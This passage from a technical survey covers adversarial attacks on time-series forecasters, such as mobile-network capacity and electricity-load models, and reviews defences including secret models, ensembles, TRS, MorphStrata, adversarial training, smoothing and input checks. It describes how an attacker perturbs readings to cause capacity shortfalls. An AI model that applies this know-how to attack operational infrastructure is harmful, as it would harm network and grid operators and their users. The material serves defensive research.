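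Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil designed an attack around several of these limits in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*. An operator uses such a forecaster to decide how much capacity to give each mobile cell. The attacker can measure a cell's traffic by listening to unencrypted control signals and change it by connecting or disconnecting devices. The attacker can change only the current reading, but each change affects every later forecast whose input window includes it.

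At each time step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and queries the target three times for a forecast, with the current reading unchanged, raised by ε, and lowered by ε. The attacker then makes whichever change seems most harmful, or leaves the reading alone. For targets that don't accept queries, Miermont and colleagues propose a surrogate trained on observed traffic, but they did not test one.

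The convolutional forecasters, trained for 25 cells in Milan, used the last six ten-minute traffic values to predict the capacity needed for the next. The loss includes a roughly fixed penalty when capacity falls short of demand, and a penalty that grows with the excess when there is too much. With ε equal to 10% of peak traffic, the attack raised the average loss from 0.13 to 0.31 and the share of forecasts that fell short of demand from 2.9% to 10.5%. It was consistently more harmful than changes of the same size in random directions.

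The attacker's estimates of future traffic did not have to be very accurate. In the test behind these figures, the typical error was about 16% of the traffic range. With the true future values, the loss added by the attack would have been about 50% larger, so experiments that assume a known future can overstate the danger by roughly this much. However, Miermont and colleagues simulated the estimates by adding random noise to the true values. A real traffic model could make systematic errors, which might mislead the attacker more often.

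The same attack did less harm on hourly data from 30 other cells than it did in Milan. The loss rose from 0.13 to 0.23 and shortages from 2.3% to 4.4%. The forecasts moved by similar amounts, 17% on average compared with 21% in Milan, but more of the Milan forecasts were just above the true demand, so a small downward push was enough to cause a shortage. An attacker who sees only how far a forecast moves could therefore misjudge the damage.

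The effect was strongest on the next forecast and faded as the altered readings left the six-value window. It could last longer if the operator retrained the model on altered data. When Miermont and colleagues trained models entirely on data with changes of 20% of peak traffic, random changes raised the loss on clean data by 0.25, while changes from the well-informed attack raised it by 0.02. They suggest the attack's changes follow a regular pattern that the model can learn without losing much accuracy. An attacker who wants lasting damage might therefore do better with random changes, which need neither a surrogate nor queries.

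None of the studies discussed here attacked a forecaster that an organisation was relying on. Liu and colleagues queried commercial services, but with public benchmark data. Miermont and colleagues used recorded traffic and models they had trained themselves. They note that operational systems are hard to get access to, and leave tests on deployed forecasters to future work.

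## Does using different or several models protect a forecast?

An attack designed for one forecaster usually works less well on another. A defender could try to weaken it further by keeping the forecaster secret, choosing an unusual one, averaging the forecasts of several, or switching between several at random.

### Secret and unusual models

Keeping a model secret can limit the damage from an attack. In Su and colleagues' tests on electricity data, the best transferred attack on iTransformer did less than a third as much damage as the white-box attack, so hiding the model would have prevented about two-thirds of the damage without affecting the clean forecasts.

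The protection ends if someone leaks the model or trains a good copy of it. The operator can't replace a model as easily as a password, because a new model trained on the same records may learn much the same sensitivities. Linear forecasters are the extreme case, because anyone who fits least squares to the same public data gets almost the same weights.

An unusual model can also offer some protection. In the same tests, attacks made using the other models damaged TimesNet's forecasts much less than the white-box attack did. But TimesNet's design is published, so an attacker who suspects the operator uses it can train their own. A private design would be harder to guess, though it may forecast less accurately than the best published models.

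Choosing a model for its low sensitivity is safer than choosing one for its rarity. Simple exponential smoothing, for example, limits the damage even if the attacker knows its formula, but it is less accurate on series with patterns it can't represent, such as a daily cycle.

### Averaging several forecasts

Suppose an operator averages four forecasts with equal weights. An attack that shifts only one of them by 1.0 MW shifts the average by 0.25 MW. If the attack shifts all four by 1.0 MW in the same direction, the average also shifts by 1.0 MW. If all four forecasters use RevIN, averaging gives no protection against a constant shift in the input, because each forecast shifts by exactly that amount.

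The attacker can reply by computing the perturbation on the whole ensemble, or on a surrogate ensemble. Take four linear forecasters whose weights have equal length and are all perpendicular. Under an L2 budget that could move any one of them by 1.0 MW, the best attack on the average moves each by 0.5 MW, so the average also moves by 0.5 MW. That is twice the damage of attacking a single member. For K forecasters whose weights have cosine r with one another, the best attack on the average has

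√((1 + (K − 1)r)/K)

times the effect of a white-box attack on one forecaster. With r = 0.5, four forecasters reduce the effect to 79%, and no number of them can reduce it below 71%.

An L∞ budget can remove the benefit entirely. If each of the four forecasters relies on a different quarter of the window, the attacker can change every reading in the window by the full budget and move every forecast by 1.0 MW. Averaging helps under L∞ only where the forecasters' weights on the same reading have opposite signs.

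Even then, one fragile member can make the average more vulnerable than the most robust member. In the earlier example, forecasters A and B had weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.4, 0.2). With ε = 0.1, a white-box attack can move A's forecast by 0.10 and B's by 0.18. Their average has weights (0.85, −0.05, 0.2), so an attack can move it by 0.11, slightly more than A's.

When only one model is fragile, the median of several forecasts is more robust than the mean. If an attack moves only one of five forecasts, however far, the median stays between the middle two of the other four. The median still shifts if the attack moves all five in the same direction.

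Averaging models' forecasts rarely reduces accuracy on clean data. The squared error of the average is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, although it can be higher than the best member's. The main drawbacks are the extra computing and maintenance.

### Training the members to differ

Ordinary training does not push the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. *TRS* (2021) proposes a training method that penalises similarity between the members' input gradients and makes each member's loss smoother.

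Dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent an attack from transferring, because a gradient describes a model at only one point. Two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere even though their decision boundaries run close together in fine zigzags. A perturbation that crosses one boundary then usually crosses the other too. If the loss is smooth, however, the gradients change slowly, so a difference at the clean input persists nearby.

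The paper proves a lower bound on transfer like the one described earlier, and also an upper bound for small budgets:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on clean data, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives any wrong label. B limits the length of the gradients, β limits how fast they change, and S is the highest gradient alignment on any input. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

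The square root is there because one perturbation can't point fully along two different gradients. But even if the gradients are perpendicular, it can go 71% as far along each as it could along one alone. Making identical gradients perpendicular therefore lowers the factor multiplying εB only from 2 to 1.71. Smaller gradients and a smoother loss can tighten the bound much more.

The training penalty has two parts. The first is the absolute cosine between each pair of members' gradients, so opposite gradients count as similar and only perpendicular ones add no penalty. The second is the largest gradient length that a short PGD search finds near each training image.

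The researchers tested ensembles of small ResNets on images. For the transfer test, they attacked ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks in several ways, making 18 attempts per image. They counted an attack on an image as successful if any attempt worked. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.02 for both attacks. ADP, GAL and DVERGE are earlier methods for making an ensemble's members differ. GAL does this by penalising only similar gradients.

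| Ensemble | Clean | Transfer attack | White-box PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.1% | – |
| ADP | 91.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 58.9% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 69.0% | 8.8% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 76.1% | 14.5% |

TRS resisted transfer best but lost 7.4 percentage points of clean accuracy. Each pass through the training data also took 3.7 times as long as with DVERGE.

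Most of the robustness came from training the members to be smooth, and also training them to differ added little. In a 50-step white-box test at the same budget, accuracy was 0.0% with only the similarity penalty, 13.8% with only the smoothness penalty and 15.1% with both.

The TRS penalties also added little to adversarial training. Under this attack, an adversarially trained ensemble still correctly classified 76.1% of the images it had classified correctly when they were clean. Adding the penalties raised the figure to 76.6%. TRS without adversarial training would score only about 17% on the same measure.

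TRS's designers measured these figures themselves, and a stronger attack could only lower them. They found that 1,000 PGD steps reduced accuracy barely more than 50 did. However, their transfer tests used surrogates with ordinary training. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a TRS ensemble as the surrogate, and the resulting attacks might transfer better.

The experiments used only classifiers, so they don't show how well TRS would work for forecasters. The absolute cosine would suit one-step forecasts, because it stays the same whether the two models' errors have the same or opposite signs. But no penalty on gradient similarity can remove a response that a model's design guarantees, such as RevIN's response to a constant shift.

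### Switching between altered copies

A *moving-target defence* changes which model is used, so the attacker can't prepare for one fixed set of parameters. Suppose an attack shifts one of four forecasters by 1.0 MW and the operator picks a forecaster at random each hour. The average shift is 0.25 MW, the same as if the operator averaged all four forecasts, but about one forecast in four shifts by the full 1.0 MW. The mean squared shift is therefore 0.25 MW² instead of 0.0625 MW². Switching may hinder an attacker who queries the system, because the answers vary, but the attacker can repeat the queries and average the results.

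Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, combined switching with averaging for a transformer forecaster. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one transformer on clean data.
2. Make copies, adding random noise to one part of each copy, such as its attention layers or its output layer.
3. Fine-tune every copy on adversarial examples.
4. For each forecast, draw several copies at random and average their predictions.

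They compared this with a similar pool whose copies had noise in every layer and with the original transformer. The table shows RMSE on data scaled to between 0 and 1, at the largest budget, ε = 0.5.

| Data | Attack | Original | Noise in every layer | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy | FGSM | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Appliance energy | BIM | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Electricity load | PGD | 0.396 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
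| Temperature | FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Temperature | PGD | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 |

The largest gain was on appliance energy, where MorphStrata reduced the error under BIM by 97.97%. Adding noise to every layer reduced it by 97.96%, so where the noise was added made almost no difference. The original model's RMSE of 3.865 under BIM means that its forecasts were far outside the range of its training data. Limiting forecasts to that range would have cut the error to about 1 or less.

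The original transformer had no adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching. A single adversarially trained transformer might have done as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues report how much the copies' errors differed under the same attack. In the worst case for each dataset and attack, the best copy's error was at most 15% below the worst copy's. So the attack either damaged every copy about equally or damaged none of them much, and either way switching would add little.

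They also found that pools tended to be more robust when their copies' weights were further apart. But weight distance is a poor measure of diversity, since two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

The FGSM tests were weak. Each began with random noise of up to ε and then took one gradient step of only 0.02, so at ε = 0.5 most of the perturbation was noise. On the temperature data, this mostly random change nearly doubled MorphStrata's error relative to the undefended model's.

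The paper doesn't report errors on clean data, so how much accuracy MorphStrata loses there is unknown. Some results suggest the loss was large on the temperature data. Under BIM, MorphStrata's RMSE was about 0.141 at every budget from 0.1 to 0.5, while the undefended model's was lower, at 0.128, for a budget of 0.1. Because MorphStrata's error didn't grow with the budget, it may already be present in the clean forecasts.

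Making and fine-tuning the copies took 6 to 91 times as long as training the original transformer. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't say which model they computed the test attacks on, and they leave attacks designed for the changing pool to future work.

### Defences that don't depend on failed transfer

Adversarial training and smoothing aim to make the forecaster itself less sensitive to altered inputs, so they can help even when the attacker knows its parameters. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tested a version of each on DeepVAR, the multivariate model the researchers had misled by altering other series.

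Mini-max defence is a form of adversarial training that alternates between training two models. An attack model learns to make harmful changes to a few series, and the forecaster learns to predict well despite them.

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of the input window and averages the resulting forecasts. The researchers also trained the smoothed forecaster on noisy data. Averaging over noise limits how much a small perturbation can matter. For d series and noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that a perturbation δ can change the predicted probability of staying below any given levels by at most

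√d · ‖δ‖/σ.

This guarantee covers only tiny changes to the readings. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For ten series of 96 readings, with every reading changed by the same amount, that requires a change of less than about 1% of σ per reading. A tighter final step in the proof would raise this limit to about 4%. The attacks in the experiments were far larger, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

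The table shows quantile loss on clean data and after the broadest attack, which could alter every series except the ones whose forecasts it targeted.

| Data | Input | No defence | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Clean | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity | Attacked | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Traffic | Clean | 0.228 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | Attacked | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
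| Taxi rides | Clean | 1.214 | 1.257 | 1.045 |
| Taxi rides | Attacked | 2.561 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
| Wikipedia views | Clean | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia views | Attacked | 0.628 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Mini-max training gave the lowest loss under this attack on all four datasets, by a wide margin on traffic and Wikipedia views. The electricity result is weak evidence, because the standard deviations were about half the size of the losses. Mini-max training also did worse than no defence on electricity when measured by average percentage error, with attacked forecasts off by 125% compared with 101%.

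Clean accuracy often improved, perhaps because training on altered data reduced overfitting. The exceptions were Wikipedia views, where mini-max training raised the clean loss by 42%, and taxi rides, where smoothing raised it by 4%. On the electricity data, tripling the smoothing noise lowered the loss under attack from 0.833 to 0.734 but raised the clean loss from 0.218 to 0.305.

Checks on incoming data work with any model, but they can reject genuine readings. Suppose a check flags any reading more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, it flags only 0.27% of clean readings, but 37% of clean 168-hour windows contain at least one flagged reading. Replacing flagged readings would harm the forecast most during real extremes, such as a heatwave. An attacker who knows the limit can stay just inside it, so comparing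 readings with an independent source, such as a second meter, is a stronger check.

### Testing a defence

A low transfer rate from one surrogate may mean only that the surrogate was a poor match for the target. The GAL ensemble classified 58.9% of images correctly under the transfer attack but only 0.3% under the white-box attack. On the electricity data, attacks from iTransformer raised TimesNet's error by only 0.1%, while attacks from SegRNN raised it by 6.9%.

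Testing more surrogates makes the defender less likely to miss a harmful attack. If one surrogate in five transfers well, a test with one surrogate chosen at random misses the danger 80% of the time, while a test with ten chosen independently misses it 11% of the time. The surrogates should differ in family, training data and lookback window, and should include an ensemble, a copy trained on the target's own forecasts, and a model with the same defence as the target. The defender should report the most harmful result as well as the average, because an attacker may find the surrogate that transfers best.

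White-box attacks should cover the whole system, including data cleaning and averaging. If the system adds noise or picks models at random, the attack should average its gradients over many draws. The attack also needs enough steps. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, the ADP ensemble's accuracy was 9.0% after 50 steps of PGD and 2.9% after 1,000.

If a query or transfer attack does more damage than the white-box attack, obstructed gradients may have kept the white-box attack from finding the model's weakness. The defender then needs a better white-box attack before claiming robustness. The defender should also run every test on a single adversarially trained forecaster with the same training budget, to see whether the extra models add protection.
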